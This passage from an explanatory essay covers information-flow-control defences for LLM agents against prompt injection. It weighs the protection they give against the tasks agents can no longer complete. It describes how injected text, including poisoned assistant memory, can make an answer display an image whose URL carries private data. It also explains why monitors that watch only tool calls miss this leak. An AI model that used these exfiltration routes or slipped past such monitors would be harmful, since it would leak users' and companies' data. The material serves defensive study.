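### An answer that sends data out when displayed

An answer can also contain an image whose address includes private data, as in several of the Copilot cases. The tool calls may all be harmless, and the data leaks when a browser fetches the image, after the agent has finished.

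A flow-control system covers this only if its designers treat display as a flow. In their tests, Costa and colleagues blocked the agent from using tools such as email to send messages containing untrusted links. But a reply to the user doesn't go through a tool, so by default no policy applies to it. Dongol's theorems explicitly assume that showing a reply has no effect the attacker can see, and Dongol gives loading an image as an example of what would break that assumption.

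The remedy is to treat the image request as a message to whoever runs the server, so that the answer's label can block it. Dongol shows that this can work in a model of a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, in which text saved to the assistant's memory later caused it to display such images. Treating the image fetch as a tool call makes the leak visible to the monitor. To stop the leak, the monitor also has to treat the saved memory as untrusted and withdraw the image tool whenever the assistant loads that memory.

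The same rule has to apply to every program that displays or processes the answer, including software that generates link previews. An ordinary link is less dangerous than an image because somebody usually has to click it, but background software may follow it first. A list of approved addresses helps if it specifies each address in full. If it approves only the site, the rest of the address could still contain a salary. Even a fixed address can leak information through an implicit flow if the assistant requests it only when a salary is above some amount, which is another reason to block outside images.

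### Whether the guarantee is worth the lost tasks

FIDES completed far fewer of AgentDojo's tasks than an unprotected agent. In return, the company gets a guarantee that holds only if its labels and policies are right. Researchers and developers disagree about whether that guarantee justifies completing fewer tasks.

Supporters can argue that the guarantee is useful because its condition is something a person can check, such as whether the supplier page has the right label. Nobody can check how a model will respond to every sentence a stranger might write. Correcting a wrong label also stops the attack however the attacker words it. Narisetty and colleagues add that structure, not detection, solved SQL injection. Some of the lost tasks are also ones the assistant ought to refuse. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues found in a small test that attacks adapted to one defence of this general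 type succeeded no more often than standard attacks.

The best argument against flow control starts with the labels. Narisetty and colleagues, who favour these defences, call label assignment the trusted base of the whole approach and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed. A company with thousands of badly maintained pages will mislabel many of them, and its guarantee won't apply to the mislabelled pages. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector has passed it. This would save labour but make the guarantee depend on the detector, and they warn against diluting the guarantee too far.

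Critics can also argue that the assistant loses the tasks people most want help with, because useful requests and supplier emails come from outside. Narisetty and colleagues say that nobody has a principled account of which tasks that act on untrusted text can be made secure. The best models now resist nearly all known attacks in standard tests. A company might reasonably accept the small remaining risk rather than lose much of its assistant's usefulness, especially if frustrated employees would otherwise paste company data into a tool with no controls.

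Much of this dispute depends on which tools the assistant has. In AgentDojo, policy checks prevent an ordinary agent from completing most of its Slack tasks but hardly any of its travel tasks, because many of the travel tools are safe to use around untrusted text. An assistant that mostly answers questions from a wiki is closer to the travel case. Ana's company could leave searching and answering largely unrestricted and apply strict rules to the few actions it can't undo, such as sending a message outside the company or copying restricted data to a page with more readers.

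The objection about wrong labels is strongest if the company relies on the guarantee alone. If it keeps its ordinary permission checks and a model that resists hidden instructions, a mislabelled page leaves it roughly where it would have been without flow control. But one wrong label could leave it worse off than before if it switches to a cheaper model that is more likely to follow hidden instructions, expecting the policy engine to catch mistakes.
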